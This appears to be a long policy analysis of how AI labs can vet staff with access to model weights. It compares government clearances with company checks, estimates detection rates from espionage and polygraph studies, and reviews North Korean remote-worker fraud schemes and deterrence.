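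Just Security proposes matching the depth of the check to the person's access. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of government restriction lists. People who query unreleased models or test them for dangerous capabilities would have their contacts reviewed. The few who could move raw weights would complete a detailed questionnaire, undergo continuous vetting, and be judged by criteria adapted from government adjudicators' guidelines.

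Paul Dabbar, who oversaw the Energy Department's laboratories in the first Trump administration, prefers stricter rules. He told the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources that department policy had once let laboratory researchers also work for China, and that the administration had banned participation in talent programs. The talent-program ban, like contact screening, targets a person's ties. But he also suggested that the Senate consider extending a ban on nationals of adversary countries from the three nuclear weapons laboratories to all 17 national laboratories.

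An advantage of a nationality ban is that applicants can't defeat it by hiding a relationship. It also responds to a Chinese law under which, Lyons notes, citizens can be imprisoned for refusing to cooperate with government requests. But it excludes every harmless person of that nationality and doesn't stop an American recruited by a foreign government. Lyons and Toner both want to keep foreign talent in American AI, and Toner asks for a "scalpel" that identifies particular people who shouldn't have access to sensitive secrets.

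Even excellent contact screening doesn't free a lab from rules based on nationality. Just Security notes that Chinese nationals fall outside the exceptions that let nationals of partner countries see certain controlled technology without a license, and that each license application covers one person. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to two of its models, even inside the United States. Regardless of how it had vetted its foreign employees, Anthropic cut them off along with everyone else until the department lifted the controls on June 30.

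### The government help on offer

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave the departments of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency 120 days, until early October, to develop partnerships with willing AI companies. The partnerships "may include" shared threat intelligence, joint security exercises and help with personnel vetting.

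The memorandum limits the agencies to what existing law and funding allow, and it does not specify which staff they would check, which files they would search, or whether noncitizens would qualify. A lab can therefore count this help as reducing insider risk only once it has an agreement that settles those points.

Mitch and colleagues had already described three forms that such help could take. The table compares them with a company's own checks.

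| Option | Whom it can cover | What the lab learns | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full clearance | US citizens in sensitive roles | Whether the person is eligible, with continuous vetting afterwards | Excludes noncitizens; investigations can be slow |
| Tailored government investigation, no clearance | Possibly foreign nationals too | The government's findings on risk; the lab decides on access | Needs new legal authority and procedures |
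| Name screening against security databases | Anyone whose name the lab submits | Pass or fail | Finds only people the government already has on file |
| Company check | Everyone the lab employs | Whatever its investigators find | No access to intelligence files; disclosure rules |

Name screening has precedents. Port workers undergo identity, criminal and terrorism checks, and chemical plants once had to screen staff against a terrorist watchlist. Mitch and colleagues report that the chemical program identified at least ten people with suspected terrorist links who had sought access, which is evidence that a simple database search can find some suspects. But we can't infer from that count what share of dangerous applicants the search missed, and a capable intelligence service would try to send someone whose name is in no database.

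A pass-fail answer would protect the government's sources. Just Security suggests that agencies could keep the sensitive information and give labs only a recommendation, which might also reduce the friction with ICRAA. But neither the lab nor the applicant could easily spot a mistake. Mitch and colleagues warn that incomplete or outdated records can flag harmless people.

The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, the part of the SL5 Standard on vetting, describes two routes, both still in development. One is a formal partnership in which the government investigates and adjudicates under its existing powers. The Task Force thinks this gives the "strongest assurance", but the partnership may need new legal authority. The other is the five-tier SenL scheme, which a lab can run alone. Thiergart and colleagues call SenL the strongest feasible private approximation of a clearance program, and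 the Task Force says it would benefit greatly from government information.

For the next few years, the most practical arrangement is probably to split the vetting between the lab and the government. The lab would interview its custodians, check their histories and review their contacts, whatever their nationality. The government would check only whether its files connect any of them to a foreign intelligence service. This would use the government's main advantage without requiring everyone to hold a clearance, although a thorough search on foreign nationals might still need new authority.

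### Whether the government can show that clearances work

A planner would want figures before assuming that government investigations stop many more insiders than company checks, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, has found serious problems with the clearance data. *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) covers 305 statistics that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence used to oversee clearances in one quarter of fiscal year 2024. GAO judged 39% of them inaccurate and another 24% incomplete. Of 42 statistics on how long clearances took, 36 were wrong, mostly because of a single calculation error that made the process look faster than it was. The agency responsible says it has since corrected its method.

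The statistics came from seven agencies that GAO did not choose as a representative sample, though together they report on over 90% of people with clearances. The errors are in counts and processing times, so they aren't evidence that clearances fail to stop spies.

More important for assigning credit, GAO found that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence uses its data to assess progress toward only one goal, timeliness. The office's overall goal, a trusted workforce, is too broad for anyone to compare planned with actual results. Even perfectly accurate timeliness figures would measure only how long an investigation takes, not how many future insiders it screens out.

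Companies publish even less about their own vetting than the government does, so the gap in published evidence doesn't favor private checks. The Task Force's "strongest assurance" is a reasonable judgment about what government investigators can see and do, but nobody has measured whether clearances produce better results than company checks. A planner should not assume a large reduction in risk just because staff are cleared.

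Delays further reduce the government's advantage. At a March 2023 hearing, Senator Mark Warner recalled a backlog of 725,000 cases in 2015 and waits of over two years for a top-secret clearance (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, *Open Hearing*, 2024). The backlog later fell by about two-thirds, and by 2023 the government had enrolled its whole national security workforce in continuous vetting. But in 2025 Mitch and colleagues still described a substantial backlog.

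The wait for an investigation matters if people start work before it finishes. If a researcher stays three years and has provisional access for the first six months, the finished investigation can't reduce risk during that first sixth of their employment. The SL5 Standard requires other safeguards for provisional access, and any credit for risk reduction during those months belongs to those safeguards.

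### Which route earns more credit against which insider

Government clearances deserve more credit than company background checks against insiders planted by a state, because intelligence files may record their hidden ties to the sponsor. That advantage disappears for staff the investigation doesn't cover and for operatives whose ties aren't in the files. A careful company check does nearly as well against a clumsy operative with an invented degree, and it can cover all staff.

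The government's advantage is smaller against people recruited after they are hired. Continuous vetting may pick up an arrest or a sudden debt, and an intelligence agency may learn from its own sources that a foreign service has approached someone. A company that rescreens its staff depends mostly on what they disclose.

Company background checks and government clearances are most evenly matched against coercion. Either can identify employees who are vulnerable to it, but much then depends on whether a threatened employee asks for help. The company can promise that employees won't lose their jobs for reporting a threat, while only the government can offer the protection from prosecution and the immigration benefits that Lyons proposes. An employee who expects to lose a clearance for reporting a threat may not tell either the company or the government.

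Company checks deserve more credit than government clearances for reducing the risk from disaffected staff and people who steal for profit. A former manager may remember threats or missing files that never reached a court or a federal database. Mitch and colleagues caution that many government vetting processes concentrate on terrorism and espionage, and might miss financial motives and negligence. Neither deserves much credit for reducing the risk from careless staff, though a past employer's account of repeated security violations is probably more useful than a clean federal record.

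## Estimating how many future insiders a background investigation screens out

A security plan needs a figure for how much vetting lowers insider risk, but neither the government's clearance statistics nor the labs' published plans provide one. A planner can estimate it from two rates. The detection rate, s, is the share of future harmful insiders whom a check flags. The false-positive rate, f, is the share of harmless people whom it flags.

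### From detection rate to risk reduction

In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 applicants, ten would one day harm the lab. That base rate of 1% is far too high, but it keeps the arithmetic easy. The lab's check has a detection rate of 30% and a false-positive rate of 10%, and the lab rejects everyone it flags. It turns away three of the ten harmful applicants and 99 of the 990 harmless ones. Seven of the remaining 898 people are harmful, so the risk per person falls from 1% to 0.78%, a reduction of about 22%.

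If a share b of applicants are harmful, and vetting rejects a share s of them and a share f of harmless applicants, then b(1 − s) of all applicants are harmful and get in, and (1 − b)(1 − f) are harmless and get in. When b is very small, almost everyone admitted is harmless, so the risk per person admitted is close to b × (1 − s)/(1 − f). With s = 0.3 and f = 0.1, vetting reduces the risk per person to 0.7/0.9, or about 78%, of what it would be without vetting.

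Stopping 30% of harmful applicants reduces risk by only 22% because the lab replaces the 102 people it rejected with others who passed the same check, and a few of the replacements will be harmful too. If the lab left those jobs empty, the number of harmful insiders would fall by the full 30%, but the extra eight points would come from having fewer people with access, not from vetting.

The fall in risk can also be written as (s − f)/(1 − f), which is zero when a check flags harmful and harmless people at the same rate, however many it rejects. Turning down 15% of candidates therefore doesn't show that a lab's vetting works. The lab would also have to show that future insiders are more likely than other candidates to be rejected.

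The formula doesn't include the base rate, so a check that cuts risk by 22% does so whether one person in 1,000 or one in 100,000 would become a harmful insider. But the base rate does determine how many innocent people the lab flags for each insider it finds, and that number is very large when the base rate is low. Monitoring staff produces false alarms for the same reason.

Recruitment and grievances often come after hiring, so s can't exceed the share of future offenders who show some sign of danger at the time of the check. If 40% of future offenders show a sign, and investigators find it and act on it half the time, s is 20%. Even perfect investigators could only raise it to 40%. Investigators may also happen to reject a future offender for an unrelated reason, such as an old debt, but they reject harmless applicants for such reasons just as often, so the formula cancels this effect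 out.

### What the polygraph example implies

The best-known worked example of screening for spies is in the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a scientific committee's review that focused on tests of US Energy Department staff. In the example, ten of 10,000 employees are spies, and the polygraph has an accuracy index of 0.90. The index is the chance that a randomly chosen spy gets a more suspicious result than a randomly chosen loyal employee, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

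Examiners can choose the threshold for failing. With a strict threshold, 1,606 people fail, of whom eight are spies and 1,598 are innocent. With a lenient one, 41 people fail, of whom two are spies and 39 are innocent. The formula gives the risk reduction for each threshold. The table's last row applies the same calculation to a less accurate test, with an index of 0.80, using figures from the National Research Council.

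| Test and threshold | Spies flagged | Innocent people flagged | Spies among those who pass | Fall in risk per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy 0.90, suspicious | 8 of 10 | 1,598 | 2 of 8,394 | 76% |
| Accuracy 0.90, lenient | 2 of 10 | 39 | 8 of 9,959 | 20% |
| Accuracy 0.80, middling | 5 of 10 | about 1,200 | 5 of about 8,800 | 43% |

To achieve the 76% reduction, the employer would have to remove 16% of its loyal workforce. A lab with 500 people would lose about 80 innocent staff and quite possibly remove no spies. The National Research Council says that an agency should treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. That spares the innocent, but it also gives each spy a second chance to pass. If the follow-up investigation clears half of the eight spies who failed the test, the detection rate falls from 80% to 40%.

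The real base rate may be much lower than one in 1,000. In *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001*, Herbig and Wiskoff (2002) counted 35 known spies active or attempting to spy in 1985, the peak year, when 4.3 million people held Defense Department clearances. Even if all 35 held such clearances, that is about one in 120,000. At that rate, the suspicious threshold would flag roughly 25,000 innocent people for every known spy. Some spies surely went undetected, but even if there were ten times as many spies, the threshold would still flag 2,500 innocent people for each one.

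Agencies seem to have preferred lenient thresholds. The National Research Council cites 8,784 counterintelligence polygraphs by the Defense Department, in which 290 people (3%) reacted significantly or volunteered substantive information. It concludes that most serious offenders would pass a test this lenient. The Energy Department later cut its own polygraph screening program from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

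Even these figures are probably too generous. The committee based its accuracy estimates on 57 studies of specific incidents, usually mock crimes, where examiners can ask about a particular act. Screening questions are vaguer. A trained spy may also use countermeasures, such as controlling their breathing, which the committee thought could seriously weaken the test.

The example matters even to AI labs that can't use polygraphs on applicants, because the National Research Council's arithmetic applies to any check of similar accuracy. The Council listed alternatives to the polygraph, including background investigations and questionnaires, and found none that had outperformed it. Background investigations could still be as accurate or better, since nobody had tested them properly. But a lab that plans on them catching 80% of future insiders with few false alarms is assuming better accuracy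 than the best-studied method has achieved.

Another problem with borrowing the 80% is that the ten spies in the example are already spying when they take the test, while most future insiders have nothing to hide when they apply. If 11% of future insiders already mean harm at that point, as the next group of studies suggests, a hiring check would reduce the risk by only about 8% at the suspicious threshold and about 2% at the lenient one.

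### What is known about convicted American spies

Most of the public evidence comes from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC). The Defense Department set it up in 1986, after the FBI caught John Walker, a Navy radioman who had sold codes to the Soviet Union for 17 years. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offenses, and records whether each held a clearance when the spying began.

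| Spying began | People | Held a clearance | Held none | Not known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 68 | 51 (75%) | 12 | 5 |
| 1980–1989 | 74 | 50 (68%) | 21 | 3 |
| 1990–2015 | 67 | 37 (55%) | 29 | 1 |

Of the 209, 138 (66%) held clearances at the time. Of the 62 who did not, 21 worked through an accomplice with access, and ten sold what they remembered from a former job. Even thorough vetting of a lab's custodians does not cover their spouses, friends and former colleagues.

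Figures from congressional auditors look even worse for vetting. GAO's *Inadequate Personnel Security Investigations Pose National Security Risks* (2000) counts 80 people convicted of espionage between 1982 and 1999. All 68 who worked for the Defense Department had undergone a background investigation and held a clearance.

These counts, however, leave out the people investigators turned away, and nobody knows how many of them would have become spies. We would need that number to turn the 138 cleared spies into a detection rate. If it were 15, s would be 10%. If it were 138, s would be 50%, and if it were 1,242, s would be 90%.

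The case studies are more informative about when insiders decide to steal or spy. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) examined 83 people convicted of taking Defense Department material between 1985 and 2017. Only nine (11%) had sought out a job in order to steal, and the researchers found no evidence of such a plan for the other 74. Fischer's *Espionage* describes Project Slammer, in which psychologists and counterintelligence specialists interviewed 30 imprisoned spies at length. None had entered a position of trust intending to spy. Convicted spies might say this to win sympathy, but the interviewers also ran psychological tests and had the case records.

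The time between getting access and betraying it varies widely. Robert Hanssen began spying about three years after joining the FBI, Harold Nicholson after about 14 years at the CIA, and Aldrich Ames after 23 years there. Half of the spies in Herbig's data who began after 1990 were 40 or older, which also suggests long gaps, though some may have received their first clearance late in life. Herbig and Wiskoff found that the spies who did the most damage had typically held positions of trust for years.

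Herbig and Wiskoff's study of 150 spies offers evidence of what an investigator could have seen at the start. They report that 80% had shown at least one behavior or condition that counts against a person under the government's adjudicative guidelines. Foreign attachments were the most common (44%), followed by debts that made the person willing to sell information (39%). Illegal drug use and heavy drinking each appeared in 27% of cases, and crimes against people or property in 7%.

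However, the ceiling on s could be lower or higher than 80%. The researchers counted anything that surfaced before or during the espionage, so a debt that arose ten years into a career counts the same as one on the application form. This problem is worse in the study by Jaros and colleagues. All 83 of their offenders matched at least one guideline, but mainly because mishandling protected information is itself grounds for refusal, and the crime had usually begun by the time they did that. Signs more likely to predate the crime were much rarer. Thirteen of the 83 had another criminal record, and nine had failed to pay their debts. Public sources also miss some signs, so the true numbers may be higher.

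The other reason is that harmless people show the same signs. Herbig and Wiskoff had no comparison group of loyal staff with clearances, and they warn that such behavior can't by itself predict espionage. Fischer makes one of the few such comparisons in *Espionage by the Numbers*. Of 148 offenders, 39% had foreign relatives, well above the share among cleared staff generally. But in most cases the relative played no part in the recruitment and usually came from a friendly country.

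An agency that rejected everyone with a relative abroad would have caught 39% of those offenders. At an AI lab, where a large share of the researchers grew up in another country, the same rule might flag half of the harmless applicants. With s at 0.39 and f at 0.5, the formula gives a 22% increase in risk per person, because the rule would remove a larger share of harmless applicants than of harmful ones.

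Other warning signs could not have existed at hiring. A work problem such as a demotion or a revoked clearance contributed to the crime in 20 of the 83 cases that Jaros and colleagues studied. Herbig and Wiskoff found a recent personal crisis, such as a divorce or a death, in 27% of their cases. One of their cases suggests that vetting can prompt the crime. Thomas Cavanagh, an engineer at the defense contractor Northrop, feared that his next reinvestigation would expose his debts and that he would lose his job. He tried to sell secrets to the Soviet Union to pay off the debts.

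Repeat checks have a mixed record. At least six people in the 2002 study received or kept a clearance while they were spying. One of them, the Army warrant officer James Hall, passed two reinvestigations despite living lavishly and giving conflicting explanations for it. But in 1990, investigators reviewing the Army codebreaker David Boone noticed his debts and took away his access. He had been spying for two years, which nobody found out until 1998. Herbig also describes how Nicholson failed a routine CIA polygraph in October 1995, 16 months after he began selling secrets, which led to the investigation that caught him.

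### Ames, Hanssen, Montes and Ivins

The Hanssen and Ames cases show that checks can fail in different ways. Hanssen had a clean enough record when he joined the FBI, and no investigator could have found espionage that he hadn't yet committed. The National Research Council estimated that even three polygraphs over his 15 years of spying would probably not have exposed him before he did considerable damage. A thorough hiring check would have done little about Ames either, because he began spying long after he was hired. The later checks on Ames are harder to excuse, because he passed two CIA polygraphs while he was working for Moscow and spending far more than his salary.

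A hiring check ought to have caught Ana Montes. According to Herbig, Marta Velazquez, a fellow student of Montes, recruited her for Cuban intelligence in the mid-1980s. In March 1985 the two traveled secretly to Cuba on false passports for training that included practice polygraphs. Montes then joined the Defense Intelligence Agency, where she became its leading analyst on Cuba and spied for about 17 years. Investigators missed her earlier recruitment because Cuban intelligence had helped to hide it.

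The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army microbiologist, mailed the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He killed himself in 2008 before any trial, so no court tested the evidence. A panel of behavioral experts later reviewed his medical records and concluded that his psychiatric history should have kept him from getting a clearance. That history was available, but nobody followed it up.

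The Hanssen and Ames cases are evidence that the maximum achievable s is low. The Montes and Ivins cases suggest that investigators can fall well short of that maximum, and that better investigators might get closer to it.

### Criminal records and integrity tests at ordinary workplaces

Because spies are so rare, it makes sense to look at more common kinds of misconduct, where researchers can follow thousands of employees. Company checks most often look for a criminal record. *Predicting the Counterproductive Employee in a Child-to-Adult Prospective Study* (Roberts, Harms and colleagues, 2007) followed 930 New Zealanders from childhood to age 26. Those diagnosed with conduct disorder as adolescents reported more misconduct at work, such as theft or fighting, but criminal convictions from before participants started work did not predict it.

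*Does a Criminal Past Predict Worker Performance?* (Lundquist, Pager and Strader 2018) used the records of about 1.3 million US military recruits. Recruits with a serious criminal history left early at about the same rate as everyone else and were promoted faster. The military had admitted them only after reviewing each case, so they were probably the most promising people with such records. The result suggests that a careful adjudicator can admit many people with a record with little harm, and that a lab that rejects all of them will mostly raise f. It doesn't show that criminal records are meaningless.

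Integrity tests are questionnaires about honesty, attitudes to theft and related traits. *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2012) combined 104 studies with 134 separate samples. The correlation between test scores and misconduct at work was 0.32, after a correction for errors in measuring misconduct. It was 0.42 when employees reported their own misconduct, but only 0.15 when researchers used employers' records. People who admit to bad attitudes on a test probably also admit to bad behavior in a survey, so employers' records are the better guide, although they miss any misconduct the employer never noticed.

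We can roughly convert a correlation of 0.15 into a detection rate by assuming that test scores and the tendency to misbehave both follow bell curves, and that 1% of staff commit serious misconduct. If an employer rejects the 10% of applicants with the worst scores, it removes about 19% of the future offenders, and risk per person falls by about 10%. With the higher correlation of 0.32, it removes about 33% of them, and risk per person falls by about a quarter. So a decent test of character helps reduce ordinary misconduct, but most future offenders still pass it.

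It is unclear whether any of this applies to espionage. Fischer asked whether spying is a unique crime or a betrayal of trust like embezzlement or police corruption, and left the question open. A greedy or resentful employee who steals weights to sell them may well resemble an embezzler. But a planted operative would have practiced the test, and a loyal employee could get a perfect score and still be coerced by a foreign government that threatens their parents.

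### The applicants nobody observes

The best way to measure s would be to give every applicant access, including those investigators wanted to reject, and see who later caused harm. No security agency will do that, so nobody learns which rejected applicants would have misused access.

Lists of convicted spies also leave out undetected spies, who probably differ from the ones who were caught. Fischer found that offenders who were stopped before passing any classified information were more likely to be substance abusers than those who succeeded. The lists therefore probably overstate how many spies show obvious signs, which makes vetting look more promising than it is.

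Counts of known offenders can make vetting look less effective than it is, because they leave out the applicants it rejected. Suppose that 100 future offenders apply to an agency, of whom 50 are planted and 50 are sincere people who will offend later. Investigators catch 45 of the planted ones and none of the others, so the agency admits five planted offenders and 50 sincere ones. Only 9% of its eventual offenders were planted, which is close to the 11% that Jaros and colleagues found. Yet the investigators stopped 45% of all the offenders and nine-tenths of the planted ones. A low share of planted spies could therefore mean either that few states try to plant anyone or that vetting stops most of the people they send.

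They can add that some recorded failures came from bad investigations rather than the limits of vetting. GAO examined 530 of the Defense Security Service's investigations and found that the vast majority did not meet federal standards, yet all 530 people received top secret clearances. John Walker had burglary convictions from his youth when he entered the Navy. Roderick Ramsay, who later helped sell NATO's war plans, had robbed a bank the same year he joined the Army. If investigators had found these facts and adjudicators had acted on them, vetting would have stopped two very damaging spies.

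Known cases of espionage are also extremely rare among people with clearances. This could be because vetting works well, or equally because very few people would ever spy, vetted or not. To tell which, researchers would need a comparable group with the same access and no vetting, and there isn't one.

The reply shows that the detection rate could be high, but the same records would also fit an agency that stopped almost nobody. In 1985 a Pentagon commission asked for research linking each ground for refusing a clearance to the likelihood of a leak. The studies that followed described the people who got through in great detail, but that can't show how many others the investigators kept out. This uncertainty is a reason for security plans to use a wide range and be cautious about the top of it, since a lab that overestimates its vetting may relax the controls that would have limited the damage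 from an insider.

### A defensible range for the detection rate

A low estimate can start from the two signs that were most likely to exist at hiring. In the 83 Defense Department cases, nine people took the job in order to steal, and 13 had another criminal record. If nobody was in both groups, they total 22 people, or 27%. If investigators find and act on such signs half the time, s is about 0.13.

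A high estimate of s is 0.4. This assumes that the concerns recorded for 80% of spies were all visible when the investigator looked, and that investigators again act on half of them. The first assumption is generous, because many of the debts, affairs and drinking problems came later.

A reasonable range for s is therefore 0.1 to 0.4. About 0.2 is a sensible working value, since the high estimate relies on the less believable assumption about timing. The range covers the investigation before a person gets access. It excludes people deterred from applying and crude frauds with false identities, whom a plan should count separately. An ordinary company check belongs near the bottom of the range, while a full government investigation may belong higher, especially if a lab has good reason to think states are trying to plant people in it.

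The false-positive rate matters as well, most of all at the low end.

| Detection rate (s) | Fall in risk if f = 0.05 | Fall in risk if f = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 16% | 11% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 33% |

A lab can't avoid this problem by assuming a very small f. If it assumes that it rejects only 2% of harmless applicants and catches 40% of future insiders, it is claiming that a future insider is 20 times as likely as a harmless applicant to fail the investigation. For the integrity tests, the ratio is about two when measured against employers' records.

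The weakest assumption behind the range is that investigators turn away half of the future offenders who show a warning sign. No study has measured that fraction, and it can't be estimated from the cleared spies in the databases, because investigators let all of them through. The range for s would be 0.05 to 0.16 if the true fraction were one in five, and 0.24 to 0.72 if it were nine in ten. A lab that wants to claim more than 0.4 could partly measure the fraction by sending invented applicants with known warning signs through its own process and counting how many its investigators stop.

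## Counting what vetting achieves: obvious risks removed and misconduct deterred

The estimated detection rate of 0.1 to 0.4 leaves out two effects of vetting. Vetting filters out people whose lies are easy to check, such as applicants using a false name, and it may deter others from applying or from misusing their access. There is good evidence that this filtering works when employers use the right checks. Deterrence is plausible, but most of the evidence for it comes from other settings.

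### Deceptions that leave a trace

Vetting works best when a record outside the applicant's control contradicts the application. Four kinds of deception often leave such a record.

| Deception | Where the trace is | Check that finds it | How a careful applicant avoids it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False identity | Face, fingerprints, the photo held by the office that issued the document | Meet the applicant and compare them with that photo | Sends a real person with real documents |
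| Invented job or degree | Payroll and university records | Contact the employer or school using details found independently | Borrows a real person's career |
| Undisclosed foreign employer or talent-program contract | Papers, patents, company registers | Search these in the original language and compare them with the disclosure form | Keeps the contract private and takes payment abroad |
| Recent serious offense | Court records | Search the courts everywhere the person has lived | Has a record only in a country that doesn't share it |

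Foreign ties are the hardest of these to check. In *Countering Insider Theft of National Security Technology* (2025), INSA, an association of US intelligence contractors and agencies, cites a review of 865 cases of Chinese espionage and illegal technology exports, more than 60 of which involved Chinese universities or professors. INSA adds that most people who steal research from American universities want to advance their careers in China. This gives them a reason to publish, patent or announce a new post, all of which a lab can search for, but someone stealing for an intelligence service has no such reason.

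A recent conviction is much easier to find, but finding it may not reduce risk. The studies of military recruits and young New Zealanders suggest that a criminal record in general is a poor predictor of later misconduct, but a lab has a stronger case for rejecting someone recently convicted of stealing from an employer.

### North Korean workers hired under false names

Many employers miss even crude deceptions. According to the FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026), North Korea has placed thousands of state-controlled workers in remote technology jobs at Western companies and takes 85–90% of their earnings. The law firm Baker McKenzie cites a US Treasury estimate that such schemes generated nearly $800 million in 2024.

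A worker abroad usually applies under a stolen American identity. The employer ships a laptop to a helper in the United States, who keeps it online so the worker can control it remotely. Some helpers host dozens of laptops in a "laptop farm". Fortune (2025) reported that each laptop at Christina Chapman's home in Arizona had a label naming the company and the stolen identity. In July 2025 a judge sentenced Chapman to eight and a half years in prison.

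Courts sentenced more people in 2026. Oleksandr Didenko received five years for selling stolen identities that workers used to get jobs at 40 companies, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in 'Laptop Farm' Scheme*. In April, Kejia Wang received nine years and Zhenxing Wang nearly eight. Their scheme used at least 80 stolen identities to get jobs at more than 100 companies, according to the department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. One worker took export-controlled files from a California defense contractor that develops AI-powered equipment.

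Courts sentenced eight laptop farmers in the five months to May. In October, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Coordinated Actions to Combat North Korean Remote IT Worker* (2026) reported charges against 14 people, operations at more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas, and the seizure of about 187 devices. The indicted group's victims included cybersecurity firms, according to Greig's *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (2026). Like the lists of convicted spies, these figures leave out everyone employers turned away, so they can't show how often hiring checks fail.

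### Which checks would have caught them

An ordinary background check can be accurate and still describe the wrong person. Conspirators in a remote IT worker scheme stole the identity of a real American, "Andrew M.", and companies shipped laptops for him to the Nashville home of a helper, Matthew Knoot, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*. A search of court records would have returned the real man's history, and his former employers would have confirmed his jobs.

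The standard check of a new employee's right to work doesn't close this gap. INSA's *Safeguarding National Security by Strengthening Identity Verification Procedures* (2026) points out that E-Verify, the federal system for confirming that right, doesn't require anyone to compare the photo on an identity document with other official records. An employer can examine the documents over video or choose almost anyone to examine them on its behalf.

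John Kurrle, a defense contractor with a top secret clearance, let conspirators apply for jobs using his identity and clearance, according to *Defense contractor pleads guilty to aiding North Korean remote worker scheme* (Kapko, 2026). They made at least 88 applications and received nine offers, including one for a generative AI project for the US military. During a video call to verify employment eligibility, the company hiring for that project noticed that the person on screen didn't match Kurrle's age or appearance. It dismissed the impostor before any work on the military contract began.

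The clearance was genuine, so checking it again would not have helped. The video call also came late, after the company had shipped a laptop and while it was paying for 32 hours of onboarding. An AI lab would do better to hand over equipment only after meeting new staff in person and comparing their faces with official photos. That would have stopped the overseas workers in the Wang and Knoot schemes, unless they had sent someone in their place.

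The FBI says that some helpers now attend interviews, take drug tests and submit fingerprints for the workers. They also rent out social media accounts with years of real activity, which weakens another INSA suggestion, to flag applicants whose phone number or internet address is less than 30 days old. A lab therefore has to keep confirming that the person it met is the one doing the work, by matching faces at login or requiring work on site. INSA also suggests rechecking employment records after hiring, since a stolen identity may appear in several jobs at once.

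These checks have to cover contractors too. Canadian HR Reporter's *Suspected North Korean operatives worked for B.C. government* (November 2026) quoted a staffing firm owner who had thought one suspected operative's résumé "ideal for the situation". A lab that meets its own hires but accepts an agency's word for its contractors leaves open what Kapko describes as the path of least resistance.

The strongest evidence for thorough vetting is that so few North Korean remote IT workers are known to have reached the US government. Sizov (2026), in *The FBI Says a North Korean Remote IT Worker Worked for a US Government Agency*, a Ukrainian account of TechCrunch's reporting, says strict vetting and clearances have largely kept them out. One exception involved contract work for the Federal Aviation Administration. The FBI found another worker at an unnamed agency in July 2026. Seol (2026), in *"Didn't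 Even Know They Were North Korean"*, says this worker was probably also a contractor, because direct hires face extensive checks. INSA knows of no confirmed case of someone getting a clearance with a synthetic identity, which combines real and invented details.

Factors other than investigators' skill may explain some of this difference. Government jobs may be less often fully remote, and agencies take fingerprints before issuing credentials. A lab that adopted only these two practices might get much of the benefit without conducting background interviews.

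A plan also shouldn't claim too much credit for keeping impostors out, because most of them would never have gained access to the weights. Suppose false identities account for 5% of the insider risk to a lab's weights, and in-person checks stop 90% of impostors. The checks lower the total risk by 4.5%, even if they also keep hundreds of impostors out of other jobs. They do nothing about people who spy under their own names. Abraham Lemma, a former IT contractor at three US agencies, pleaded guilty in November 2026 to conspiring to commit espionage for Ethiopia, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former U.S. Government Contractor Pleads Guilty to Spying for Ethiopia* (2026).

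### How vetting might deter

Suppose an applicant is hiding a paid contract with a foreign company. The job is worth B more to them than their next-best option, exposure would cost them L, and they think the chance of discovery is p. If applying costs nothing, they gain on average by applying only when (1 − p)B is greater than pL, so they should stay away if p is above B/(B + L). If the job is worth an extra $100,000 and exposure would cost $300,000 in lost earnings and reputation, a chance of discovery above 25% should deter them.

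A false answer on a disclosure form raises L because it gives the lab grounds for dismissal, and on a government form it can also lead to prosecution. But a worker in China using a stolen name loses little more than the time spent applying. If L is $1,000, only a chance of discovery above 99% would deter them. Kurrle's conspirators got no offer from about 90% of their applications, probably mostly for ordinary reasons, and the scheme still made money for a while.

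Deterrence depends on the applicant's own estimate of p. A secret check can catch people but can't deter them. To deter people, a lab has to announce that it checks foreign ties, while keeping some of its methods private.

### What the evidence on deterrence supports

Admissions during screening, such as those in the Defense Department's polygraph program, show that some people think examiners might find them out. Psychologists have found that people tend to admit more when they believe a machine can detect their lies. But people who confess during screening were not deterred from applying, so their admissions count as evidence of filtering rather than deterrence. The National Research Council found many anecdotes about admissions during polygraphs, but no direct scientific evidence of how useful the tests are.

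Withdrawn applications would be better evidence of deterrence if we knew why people withdrew. Some applicants who drop out after seeing a long questionnaire may be hiding something, while others may have accepted another offer or may not want to list every foreign friend. If harmful and harmless people withdraw at the same rate, the risk per person hired doesn't change. No public data separate these groups for clearances or for AI labs, so it is plausible, but not established, that withdrawals show deterrence.

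Research on ordinary crime is much stronger. The criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in a 2013 review, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, that the certainty of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. In the calculation above, doubling p raises the expected penalty as much as doubling L, but real offenders don't seem to weigh the two equally. If applicants behave similarly, a lab would gain more from checking more of their answers than from adding a sterner warning to the form.

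Robert Hanssen's case fits that pattern. He risked life in prison, but *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) reports that a Justice Department review listed a "lack of deterrence" among the reasons for his spying, meaning he was confident he could get away with it. His other reasons included money and a lifelong fascination with espionage, so the case doesn't show that a better chance of detection would have stopped him.

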